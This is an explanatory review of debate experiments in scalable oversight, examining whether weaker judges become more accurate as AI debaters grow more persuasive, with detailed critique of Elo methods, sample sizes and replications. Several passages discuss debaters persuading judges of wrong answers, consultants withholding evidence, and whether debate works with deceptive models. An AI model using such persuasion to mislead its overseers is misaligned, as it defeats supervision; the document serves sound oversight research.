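# Statistical robustness of the trend between debater strength and judge accuracy

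## What a debater-strength trend is and how it is measured

Debate is a proposed method for supervising an AI system that knows more or reasons better than whoever checks its work. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI, in which the debater that convinces the judge gets the reward. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that seeks ways to supervise AI systems that still work when those systems are more capable than their supervisors.

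Several experiments since 2023 have tested whether judges do better or worse as debaters improve. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer after reading the debate. Debater strength, or persuasiveness, is how often a debater persuades the judge, whichever answer it defends. The strength trend is the slope of judge accuracy against debater strength, and it is positive if judges are more accurate when debaters are more persuasive.

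### Why the slope matters

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is right, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. As partial support, they replace the human judge with an algorithm limited to quick (polynomial-time) computations. They prove that two perfect debaters could lead it to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. A judge who sees one answer and its justification, with no opponent to attack it, can reach the right answer only on problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check.

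The theorem applies to perfect play, which real debaters don't achieve. As they improve, judge accuracy might rise steadily, or it might rise and then fall once they become good at misleading the judge. Supervisors need to know which happens before they rely on debate to oversee a stronger model, because by then nobody may know the correct answers. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers, keep the judge the same, and measure how accuracy changes as the debaters get stronger.

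In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues write that a key objective of scalable oversight is for judge accuracy to rise as AI capability rises. Julian Michael, who has run several debate experiments, said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that a positive trend is evidence that "if we keep optimizing the stronger AI, we'll be in good shape." The trend also bears on formal safety arguments. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Geoffrey Irving and colleagues base a case for deploying an AI research agent on four claims, one of which is that good performance in the debate game implies that the system is mostly honest. If judge accuracy fell as debaters got stronger, that would count against this claim.

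Judge accuracy does not necessarily rise with debater strength. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a given skill gap, but that rate still fell as the overseen system's lead grew. A single comparison of accuracy with and without debate does not establish the direction of the trend either. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as judge from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop could be chance (p = 0.068). A flat trend at high accuracy would be tolerable for supervision, but a falling trend would not.

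### One debate, from question to verdict

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to read whole stories and articles, averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and to write questions that a skimmer would get wrong. Of the 6,737 questions, 3,360 form a hard subset of questions that most people missed when they had 45 seconds to search the text. Readers without a time limit answered 89.1% of the hard questions correctly.

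Debate researchers take a question about a text, keep the correct answer and one wrong answer, usually the most tempting, and hide the text from the judge. They favour old science-fiction stories because a judge cannot guess the plot from general knowledge and so gets almost all their information from the debaters. In 91% of the debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before the arguments began.

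*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes an example transcript in which the question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a story. Both answers describe her as the friend and neighbour of a boy named Eddie, whom she joins on a hike. In the correct answer, they look for radioactive rock, find none and eat lunch, while in the wrong one Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

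Both debaters have the full story. In the first round they write at the same time, without seeing each other's text. Debater A, who has the correct answer, quotes a line about having searched most of the forenoon and another about eating sandwiches. Debater B quotes a genuine passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make ordinary elements radioactive. A simple program marks quotations that exactly match the story as verified, and the judge has instructions to trust only those.

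In the second round, Debater A replies that the isotope lesson takes place over dinner, well after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is. Debater B cites more of Eddie's physics and calls the hike an educational journey. By the third round, Debater B claims only that Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The human judge chooses A with 85% confidence because the isotope conversation seems to happen at dinner.

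The mother's line mattered most here. A weaker Debater A might have missed it, and a stronger Debater B might have found passages that were harder to place in time. The trend is hard to predict because more skill helps either side.

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experiments usually assign the sides, so one debater must defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues ran three rounds and rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, because model judges tend to prefer longer arguments.

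Consultancy, the usual comparison protocol, is close to debate without Debater A. One model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent, and the judge can only ask it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model learns to produce whatever looks right to the rater. The consultant defends the correct answer half the time, and judge accuracy is the average over both assignments. A consultant that always persuaded its judge would therefore produce an accuracy of exactly 50%. In debate, only one side can persuade the judge, so a general rise in persuasiveness does not push accuracy towards 50% in the same way.

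### What the debaters have that the judge lacks

The hidden story creates an information gap because the debaters can read it and the judge cannot. This approach goes back to Irving and colleagues, who had no debaters smarter than people and so gave the debaters more information than the judge instead. In their small experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only a few pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the opposing debaters chose the six pixels.

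In a reasoning gap, the judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters are more capable. Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap, adding mathematics, logic and science questions with no hidden text. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a more recent paper by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, includes a pairing in which Claude Opus 4.6 debates code and logic problems and the slightly weaker Opus 4.5 judges. Experimenters can also give the debaters tools that the judge lacks, as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) does for grade-school mathematics.

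A trend found across one gap may not carry over to the other. A judge who cannot see the story has to use the debate, but a judge who can see the whole problem can work it out alone and ignore the transcript, which makes the quality of the debaters matter less. The long-run worry about advanced AI is largely about reasoning, so the reasoning gap matters more, even though debate is easier to study when the story is hidden.

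### From win rates to a plot

Measuring a slope requires debaters of different strengths. Researchers get them by using different models, by training a model to win debates, or by best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N candidate arguments and a preference model keeps the one it rates most persuasive. Khan and colleagues gave their preference model roughly the judge's instructions and no access to the story, so increasing N in effect optimises the arguments harder against the judge.

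Different debaters then face each other in cross-play debates. Each pair argues the same questions twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. A debater's win rate is the share of these debates in which the judge picks its answer. Calculating the win rate requires no answer key, so supervisors could track debater strength even on questions that nobody can grade.

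An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, turns many such win rates into one number per debater. For debaters with ratings E1 and E2, the expected win rate of the first is

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

Debaters with equal ratings each have an expected win rate of 50%. If the first debater is 100 points ahead, the power-of-ten term is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and the first debater's expected win rate is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%. Only the differences between ratings affect these predictions, so experimenters set one debater's rating to zero and choose the others to match the observed win rates as closely as possible. Some studies use win rates without converting them to ratings. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, measures strength as a model's win rate against versions of itself saved at other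 stages of training.

Experimenters measure judge accuracy through self-play, in which two copies of one debater take opposite sides, and they need the answer key to score the judge's decisions. Because the copies are equally skilled, neither can win by being the better debater. If the judge favours the correct answer, that preference must come from the answers themselves or from how the model argues each side.

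The plot has one point per debater, with Elo rating from cross-play on the horizontal axis and judge accuracy in self-play on the vertical axis. The strength trend is the slope of a line through the points. Khan and colleagues used 291 questions for cross-play and a separate set of 400 for self-play, so that the quirks of one set could not affect both axes.

Each point on the trend has some error, and its standard error measures how far the measured accuracy would typically be from the true value if experimenters drew a fresh set of questions of the same size. For right-or-wrong scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. An accuracy of 75% on 400 questions therefore has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard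 errors to either side of the measured accuracy, so here it runs from about 71% to 79%. If experimenters repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true accuracy.

### Why persuasive debaters need not make accurate judges

It is tempting to assume that better arguments must lead to better verdicts. The Elo formula shows why they need not. Khan and colleagues also split each debater into two players, one with a rating for defending correct answers and one with a rating for defending incorrect answers. In self-play these two players meet, so the expected judge accuracy is

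expected judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((incorrect rating − correct rating)/400))

Overall strength no longer appears, leaving only the correct-side advantage, which is the correct rating minus the incorrect rating. The invented debaters below illustrate this, using the midpoint of the two ratings as the measure of overall strength.

| Invented debater | Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Strength | Advantage | Expected judge accuracy |
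|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | −50 | 0 | 100 | 64% |
| Improves equally on both sides | 150 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 64% |
| Improves more when right | 200 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 76% |
| Improves more when wrong | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

The last three debaters are equally persuasive, but the judge's accuracy differs greatly among them. A positive strength trend appears only if the advantage of arguing the correct side grows as debaters get stronger.

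There is some reason to expect judge accuracy in debate to rise with debater strength. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of human judges' mistakes in debates between people to the honest debater missing an argument or a piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater should do less often. In consultancy, 52% of the errors came from consultants withholding the relevant evidence from the judge, a problem that more skill should make worse. However, Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by what they already believe, which a strong debater could learn to exploit.

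The advantage can also be large because many language models have had training that encourages honesty, and some concede when told to defend a false answer. Khan and colleagues note that if a model always conceded on the wrong side, judge accuracy would be 100%, but we would learn nothing about debate. If stronger models conceded more often, the plot would slope upwards even if their arguments were no better.

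Even without concessions, a reported slope needs four checks. The first is the number of questions. With 400, each accuracy estimate is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so a rise of that size between weak and strong debaters could be noise. Second, the debaters have to differ enough in strength, because if their Elo ratings are close, small rating errors can reorder the points and change the slope. Third, accuracy needs room to rise. A judge already close to the score it would get by reading the story itself can gain little from better debaters, so the line will flatten however honest they are. Finally, the slope should hold when the protocol changes, such as the number of rounds, the use of verified quotations or the choice of judge. If it depends on one particular protocol, it is weak evidence about debate in general.

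## The 2024 reading-comprehension result that stronger debaters help judges

Most later work on the strength trend goes back to a single plot by Khan and colleagues. They built 20 AI debaters, rated how persuasive each was, and measured how often a judge found the correct answer when each debater argued against a copy of itself. The judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. Michael and colleagues had tried AI debaters on the same dataset in 2023 without positive results.

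### Twenty debaters from four models

The debaters were built on four language models, all since superseded. Seven used GPT-4-Turbo, seven used Claude 2.1, five used GPT-3.5-Turbo and one used Claude 1.3. Debaters built on the same model differed in how much searching and rewriting went into each argument.

Most variants used best-of-N, which selects the most persuasive of N candidate arguments, with N running from 1 (a single attempt) to 32. Persuasiveness is hard to judge in this protocol because both debaters write at once, so the opponent's argument doesn't exist yet. Khan and colleagues instead used a stock line in which the opponent only insists that its own answer is best. GPT-4-Turbo read each candidate with the stock line, and the probability it gave to the candidate's side became the candidate's score. In one example, about how a narrator regards a man named Gorb, a candidate that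 scored 99.98% was preferred to one that scored 95%.

The other method was critique-and-refinement. A second model that has read the story writes several critiques of a draft, such as that it repeats a quotation or overlooks a better one. A preference model picks the most helpful critique, and the debater rewrites its argument. Two of the 20 debaters combined this with best-of-4. Critique-and-refinement made debaters more persuasive than a single attempt did, but best-of-N worked better. Critiques also made concessions more common, because they can call for evidence that the wrong side doesn't have.

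### Forty matches

Having all 20 debaters play each other would take 190 matches, so Khan and colleagues ran a Swiss tournament, a chess format in which players meet opponents with similar records. The starting order was based on smaller trial tournaments. In each round, each debater played the closest-ranked opponent they had not yet met. Winners earned a point, and the new scores set the order for the next round. The format called for five rounds, but the team stopped after four because the ratings already looked representative and a fifth round would have been a poor use of compute.

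That left 40 matches. Each covered 291 questions with the answers assigned both ways, so the tournament contained about 23,000 debates and produced 80 win rates. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates during the tournament, and Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts afterwards. The table gives the first debater's win rate in five of the matches.

| First debater | Second debater | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
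|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, single attempt | 86.5% | 78.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, single attempt | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | Claude 2.1, single attempt | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | 53.5% | 56.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 49.7% |

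Most matches were close, as expected from a format that pairs debaters of similar strength. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 29 of the 40 matches had a win rate between 40% and 60%. Extra sampling helped GPT-3.5-Turbo a lot, but GPT-4-Turbo gained almost nothing beyond best-of-8.

The researchers fitted the Elo ratings by minimising the squared differences between predicted and observed win rates, with the single-attempt Claude 2.1 debater's rating fixed at zero. As a check, they computed ratings with another system, TrueSkill, and the two sets correlated at 0.989 or higher for every judge. Both sets used the same 40 matches, so the agreement shows only that the choice of rating system mattered little. A new tournament might have produced different ratings.

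The paper's text gives Elo ratings for only three debaters, computed across the three judges: 141 for GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, 79 for Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Three matches link the best-of-32 GPT-4-Turbo debater to the single-attempt GPT-3.5-Turbo debater, so converting each win rate to an Elo gap and adding the gaps gives a rough estimate of the full range. The total is about 400 points with GPT-4-Turbo judging, 320 with Claude 2.1 and 250 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. This fits the authors' observation that stronger judges separate good arguments from bad ones more sharply.

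A Swiss tournament saves money, but each debater faces only four opponents, and those opponents differ from one debater to another. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) uses the same win rate and Elo model with only four debaters. Every pair could therefore play, and all the debaters faced the same opposition.

### Judge accuracy rose with Elo

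Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive on the correct side, and that this correct-side advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall Elo. The real debaters thus resembled the invented debater in the previous section that improves more when arguing the correct side.

If that pattern holds on new questions, judge accuracy in self-play should also rise with debater Elo. The researchers ran each of the 20 debaters against itself on the separate set of 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo judging, and found what they call "a strong correlation" between judge accuracy and debater Elo.

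The paper presents the rise in judge accuracy as a scatter plot, and its text and tables do not give a slope, a correlation coefficient, a p-value or the 20 accuracies. The researchers resampled their data 1,000 times to get confidence intervals for the Elo ratings, but those intervals are also missing from the text. When two copies of one strong debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, debated each other, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 75.6% of the time. By the Elo formula, this corresponds to a correct-side advantage of about 200 points. The text gives no matching figure for the weakest debaters, so readers have to estimate the size of the improvement from the plot.

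The slope was also positive with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. This is evidence that the best-of-N arguments, which GPT-4-Turbo had selected, did not work only by exploiting that model's quirks, since the other two judges would probably not have become more accurate if they had. But all three judges assessed the same debates, so their results are not independent. An unlucky choice of questions or debaters would have affected all three slopes.

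A positive slope also doesn't mean that debate helps a given judge much. Dan Valentine, one of the paper's authors, wrote in an online discussion that debate "massively beats baselines" with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, only slightly helps Claude 2.1, and gives no clear signal for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The weaker judges' accuracy still rose with debater strength, even though debate itself added little.

### Consultancy went the other way

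The researchers applied the same two methods to consultants. As consultants became more persuasive, judge accuracy fell. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge and best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo consultants, accuracy was 54%, not much better than the 48% the judge scored with only the question and the two answers.

Part of this fall is arithmetic, since a consultant that always persuades its judge produces an accuracy of 50%. More generally,

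judge accuracy = 50% + (win rate when right − win rate when wrong) / 2

where the win rate is the share of consultancies in which the judge agrees with the consultant. Take an invented consultant that wins 90% of the time when right and 60% when wrong. It wins 75% overall, and the judge's accuracy is 65%. Suppose optimisation raises these win rates to 95% and 85%. The consultant now wins 90% overall, and accuracy drops to 55%.

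At that level of persuasiveness, consultancy could not have produced much higher judge accuracy. To win 90% of the time overall, even a consultant that always won when right would have to win 80% of the time when wrong, which caps accuracy at 60%. Debate has no such cap, so the contrast between the two protocols looks more dramatic than it is.

The fitted line also calls for caution because Khan and colleagues added an artificial data point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy. That point is correct by definition, but it helps pull the line downwards.

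Still, the cap doesn't explain why wrong consultants gained more from optimisation than right ones. The authors suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so the wrong side had more room to improve. In debate, the correct side's advantage grew as debaters improved, even though the wrong side's greater room for improvement might have been expected to shrink it. This is probably because an opponent can quote the passages that a dishonest debater leaves out, whereas the judge in a consultancy has to guess that they exist.

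A side-by-side plot in the paper shows accuracy rising with win rate in debate and falling in consultancy. It includes only nine of the 20 debaters, the GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 experts that used best-of-N. The authors say they left the rest out for simplicity. A later study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, gave consultancy a fairer test by adding two stronger versions of the protocol. The best of them closed most of the accuracy gap with debate, but judges still did not become more accurate as the models became more skilled.

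### What the design does well

Several features of the experiment make the upward slope more believable, most importantly its use of separate questions to measure debater strength and judge accuracy. Random errors in the strength ratings therefore tend to flatten the slope, so they are unlikely to have created it on their own.

It also helps that each pair of debaters swapped sides. The judge models tended to favour answers in a particular position, so the researchers had them assess every transcript twice, with the answers in swapped positions. The word limits also mattered, because debaters told to write longer arguments got higher Elo ratings.

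Measuring strength by Elo, which needs no correct labels, also protected the experiment from an error. The researchers tuned the debaters' instructions to raise Elo rather than judge accuracy. Tuning for accuracy could have rewarded debaters for giving up when assigned the wrong answer. Conceding loses the debate, so it lowers the debater's rating while raising the judge's accuracy. On the plot, this moves the debater up and to the left, which works against a positive slope unless the stronger models concede more.

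Concessions were a problem. One small change to their instructions made consultants concede on an extra 3% of the questions. The authors gave both sides the same instructions apart from the assigned answer. They advise against telling a debater that its answer is wrong, or coaching it to deceive, because models with honesty training then tend to concede.

### Limits of the experiment

The whole trend comes from one type of question. From QuALITY's science-fiction stories, the researchers kept only questions that every reader without a time limit answered correctly and rated as unambiguous, and that fewer than half of readers got right in 45 seconds. These questions suit debate because the wrong answer is tempting but the story establishes the right one. That also helps the honest debater, because the story usually contains a decisive passage to find. Questions with mixed evidence might make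 it easier for a strong debater to defend the wrong answer.

In the main runs the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the strongest debaters, so its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. The experiment therefore tests debate when the judge has less information than the debaters, and provides little evidence about debate when the judge is worse at reasoning.

The same team had earlier tried debate without hidden text, with poor results. When GPT-4 both debated and judged, with the same information in both roles, debate did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than asking the model directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When GPT-4 debated and the weaker Claude 2 judged, the judge did no better than it did alone on tasks such as MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. On GPQA, which contains very hard science questions, the debaters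 seemed to know too little to build a persuasive case.

These failures concern the level of judge accuracy rather than its trend with debater strength, since the team did not compare many debaters of different strengths on those tasks. Accuracy might still have risen with debater strength while staying below the judge's unaided score. Valentine does not consider the failures strong evidence, because the team spent only a few weeks on these tasks and trained no models for them.

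The results also depend on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who has never read the original could not tell. They expect useful forms of debate to need some equivalent, such as experimental data in physics or access to simulators in mathematics. It is an open question whether debate would work as well when the relevant evidence is spread across a scientific literature, or when a model knows something it cannot cite.

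Another worry is where the correct-side advantage comes from. All four models had training that encourages honesty, and the authors say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* fits separate ratings for debaters arguing for and against their prior stance, and finds that they are more persuasive when arguing for it. On QuALITY, a debater that has read the story will usually believe the correct answer, so the plot would look much the same whether the truth is easier to defend or models argue better for what they believe. Only the first explanation would be reassuring about a model that is comfortable lying.

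None of the 20 debaters was trained to win debates. Best-of-N picks the most persuasive of the arguments a model already tends to write, while training could teach it new ways to persuade. The paper calls the result "weak evidence" that debate between ideal players would produce true answers.

### Early reactions

The paper appeared in February 2024, and that summer Khan and colleagues won a Best Paper award for it at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Some early readers liked the work but thought its presentation was overstated. One complained that the title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, sounds like a general law when the paper reports one set of experiments. He suggested that changing "leads" to "led" would be enough. He worried that people working on AI policy might read only the title and conclude that persuasive AI is good for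 truth in general. Another reader defended the title as normal for the field but objected that the abstract did not mention how narrow the task was.

The complaint about the title is fair, because the title can be read as a claim about persuasion in general. The experiment found that selecting for persuasive arguments helped judges when an equally skilled opponent could reply with verified quotations. In the same paper, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. A reader who applied the title to settings where one AI system advises one person would wrongly expect persuasiveness to improve accuracy.

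Valentine accepted the criticism of the abstract and said the team would add caveats. The full paper's abstract now specifies the QuALITY task and says that the judges were otherwise as capable as the debaters. The abstract that Khan and colleagues published in the conference proceedings has neither qualification.

Valentine wrote that the link between judge accuracy and debater Elo "was only tested in QuALITY" and that he would like someone to try to replicate it on other datasets. He thought the slope would be worth measuring even where debate failed to beat the judge working alone. He also wrote that he would not be surprised if the relationship broke down when human debaters knew their judge was a language model and tried strange strategies to exploit it. He said this would not change his view of debate much, because current language models are far more vulnerable than people to such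 attacks.

In July 2024, five months after the original paper appeared, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison of Elo and judge accuracy beyond QuALITY. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the original paper's hidden-story debates and its self-play definition of judge accuracy.

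## Repeats with other models and other tasks

Five later experiments have measured judge accuracy against debater strength without training the debaters to win. Two closely follow the method of Khan and colleagues, and one of these also reuses their questions. The other three also test whether stronger debaters help judges, but change the judge or the measure of strength. When the judge could not see the text, one experiment found a weaker trend and another found that accuracy did not change with debater strength. Results also disagree among experiments where the judge can see the whole problem.

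### Hidden texts and open problems

Kenton and colleagues covered the most tasks. They drew 128 questions from each dataset and compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5, one with a single attempt and one with best-of-4. So most of the variation in strength came from differences between models rather than from extra sampling. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the main judge and Gemini Pro 1.0 was the second. The Elo ratings came from 512 cross-play debates in which each side made only an opening argument.

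Three of the tasks had an information gap. The first used the same 400 QuALITY questions on which Khan and colleagues had measured judge accuracy, so it repeated both their method and their data with mostly different models. The second used BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third used graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and only the debaters could see an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

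On these tasks, stronger models had higher Elo ratings and the judge was more accurate when they debated. There was no clear trend on the five closed tasks, where the judge sees everything the debaters see, and the debaters were closer together in both Elo and judge accuracy. These tasks covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, grade-school mathematics, formal logic, and the GPQA questions without the explanation. The paper calls the overall effect "relatively small" and suggests that the original finding may not generalise robustly beyond QuALITY.

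The ratings for each side help explain the difference. All five debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, especially on closed tasks. This advantage grew slightly with Elo on hidden-text tasks but showed no clear growth on closed tasks.

The paper's introduction lists as a finding that stronger debaters lead to higher judge accuracy "across a range of tasks", but the detailed results show this clearly only for the tasks with hidden text. Even there, the main plots pool three tasks, and one of them, the GPQA version, probably favours a positive slope. Its hidden text explains why the correct answer is correct. A capable debater defending that answer can quote the text, while the opponent has to argue against it, so better debaters would help the judge almost by design.

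Judge bias may also have affected the ratings. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges favor text from their own model family. Gemini Pro 1.0 gave broadly similar results as judge, but rated Gemma 7B, also a Google model, relatively higher. The plot has only five points, so moving one can change the slope considerably.

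### Why better arguments may not reach the judge

On closed tasks, the judge can ignore the debaters and work alone. An error analysis by Kenton and colleagues suggests another reason for the unclear trend. They read 24 debates that the Gemini Pro 1.5 judge had decided wrongly, 12 from the logic task and 12 from TruthfulQA.

In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use it. In the twelfth, the honest debater argued poorly. The TruthfulQA mistakes were more varied. Six came from ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favour, and two from weak arguments by the honest debater. In two more the judge was inattentive, and in one it made a logical error. The last needed outside information to settle.

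Poor honest debating thus explains three of the 24 mistakes (12.5%). The comparable share was 46% in the hidden-text debates between people that Michael and colleagues studied. If most errors happen after the honest debater has already made the decisive point, a more skilled debater can't correct many of them. This is a plausible reason for the flat trend on closed tasks, though the exact share is uncertain because the sample is small and covers only one judge. It also suggests that a judge better at following arguments might benefit more from strong debaters.

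### Grade-school mathematics, twice

In a small follow-up later in 2024, researchers applied Kenton and colleagues' method to GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. They generated a wrong answer with supporting work for each of 100 questions, then ran one-round debates. The seven debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three small Llama models. Each debater debated every other. The four judges were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B.

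More persuasive debaters did not produce more accurate judges. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge working alone. This agrees with the closed-task results of Kenton and colleagues, although GSM8K was already among their tasks.

The ratings in this experiment are hard to interpret as a measure of skill. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, even though GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were in the pool. The Llama 2 7B judge sided most often with Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but neither Llama judge did. If a familiar style is the main thing that persuades a judge, a flat slope is weak evidence about the effect of better mathematical arguments.

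*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* reached the opposite conclusion on the same dataset in 2025. It also used 100 questions, with GPT-4o mini as the only judge. Its five debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The paper reports reproducing the result of Khan and colleagues.

However, they changed both axes of the plot. They replaced judge accuracy with the agent score difference, which is how much higher a debater would score by arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one. They replaced Elo with the expected agent score, which is a debater's average score if it tended to choose the higher-scoring side. Both measures are calculated from the probabilities that the judge assigns after reading the debate.

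The formulas show why this matters. Suppose two copies of a model debate each other simultaneously, and the judge ends up giving the correct answer a probability p. Under the paper's squared-error scoring rule, arguing for the correct answer earns −2(1 − p)², while arguing for the wrong answer earns −2p². Therefore

agent score difference = 2p² − 2(1 − p)² = 4p − 2

expected agent score = −2(1 − p)² × q − 2p² × (1 − q), where q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4p − 2)))

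Here q is the probability that the debater chooses the correct side. When p is 80%, the agent score difference is 1.2 and the expected agent score is about −0.36. When p is 90%, they are 1.6 and about −0.29. Both rise because the judge is more confident in the right answer, without any debater having to beat another. The expected agent score would be the same at p = 20% as at p = 80%, so in this setting it measures how decisive the judge is.

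If the judge is usually right, this method can produce a positive slope even when the debaters are equally persuasive. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring strength in cross-play, on separate questions. The later result does not offset the negative result from 2024.

The slopes also varied widely between versions of the same protocol, from 0.67 to 1.96 across four versions of debate and from −7.2 to 6.8 across four versions of consultancy that differed only in who spoke first and the number of turns. A slope fitted through five debaters can evidently change sign after minor changes to the protocol. The steepest positive slope, 12.1, came from a protocol in which the judge reads one argument with no opponent, so the rise, even taken at face value, was not unique to debate. The authors describe their experiments as small and demonstrative, and recommend testing more questions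 and models.

### A judge trained to read debates

Another 2024 experiment suggested that an open problem can show a positive trend if the judge has been trained. The researchers used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark with ten answer options per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong options, which left two answers to debate. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to pick the correct answer, using 500 debates between copies of GPT-4o.

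The comparison was a "blind" judge trained on the same 500 questions without debates. This is a fairer baseline than an untrained judge, because it gets the same practice with the questions as the judge that sees debates. Debate raised accuracy by about six percentage points for GPT-3.5, and by a similar amount for GPT-4o mini trained the same way. The trained GPT-3.5 judge's accuracy also rose with the Elo ratings of the debaters, who included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

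A commenter objected that the trend might reflect the judge's training data. The judge was trained on GPT-4o debates, so it would probably do best on those. Debates by GPT-4o mini would be less familiar, and debates by GPT-3.5 less familiar still. Accuracy would then fall as the debaters got weaker even if the quality of their arguments made no difference. The commenter added that this explanation accounts less well for the Elo ratings, which also came out in the expected order.

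One of the researchers replied that the ratings stay roughly the same with an untrained judge. He proposed an alternative plot in which each debater gets its own judge, trained only on that debater's debates, while an untrained judge supplies the ratings. He expected this to give roughly the same graph.

The reply answers half of the objection. If an untrained judge gives similar ratings, training has not distorted the measure of strength. But the objection was mainly about accuracy, and on that point the reply offers only a prediction. Training one judge per debater would be a good test, because every judge would then see familiar debates. The untrained GPT-3.5 judge provides a little more evidence. It ordered the debaters similarly, but it did not reach the blind judge's accuracy with any of them.

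The commenter also found it odd that best-of-4 did not raise the debaters' Elo. The researcher agreed, but noted that the difference was not significant given the confidence intervals. The trend therefore depends mainly on differences between a few OpenAI models, whose debates also vary in how similar they are to the training debates. The result is promising for trained judges, but the commenter's explanation has not been ruled out.

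### Thirteen models and a flat line

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which compared four oversight games and found that debate had the highest success rate. Thirteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to ChatGPT-4o, served as both debaters and judges on 20 questions from each of four datasets. The datasets were QuALITY (with the story hidden from the judge), TruthfulQA, BoolQ and the logic task that Kenton and colleagues used.

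This experiment looks for a similar trend using a different measure of strength. The horizontal axis shows each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers and vote for the better one. The rating measures general ability, and a model can be capable without being especially persuasive. General ability may be the more useful measure for supervision, since the worry is about AI systems becoming more capable overall.

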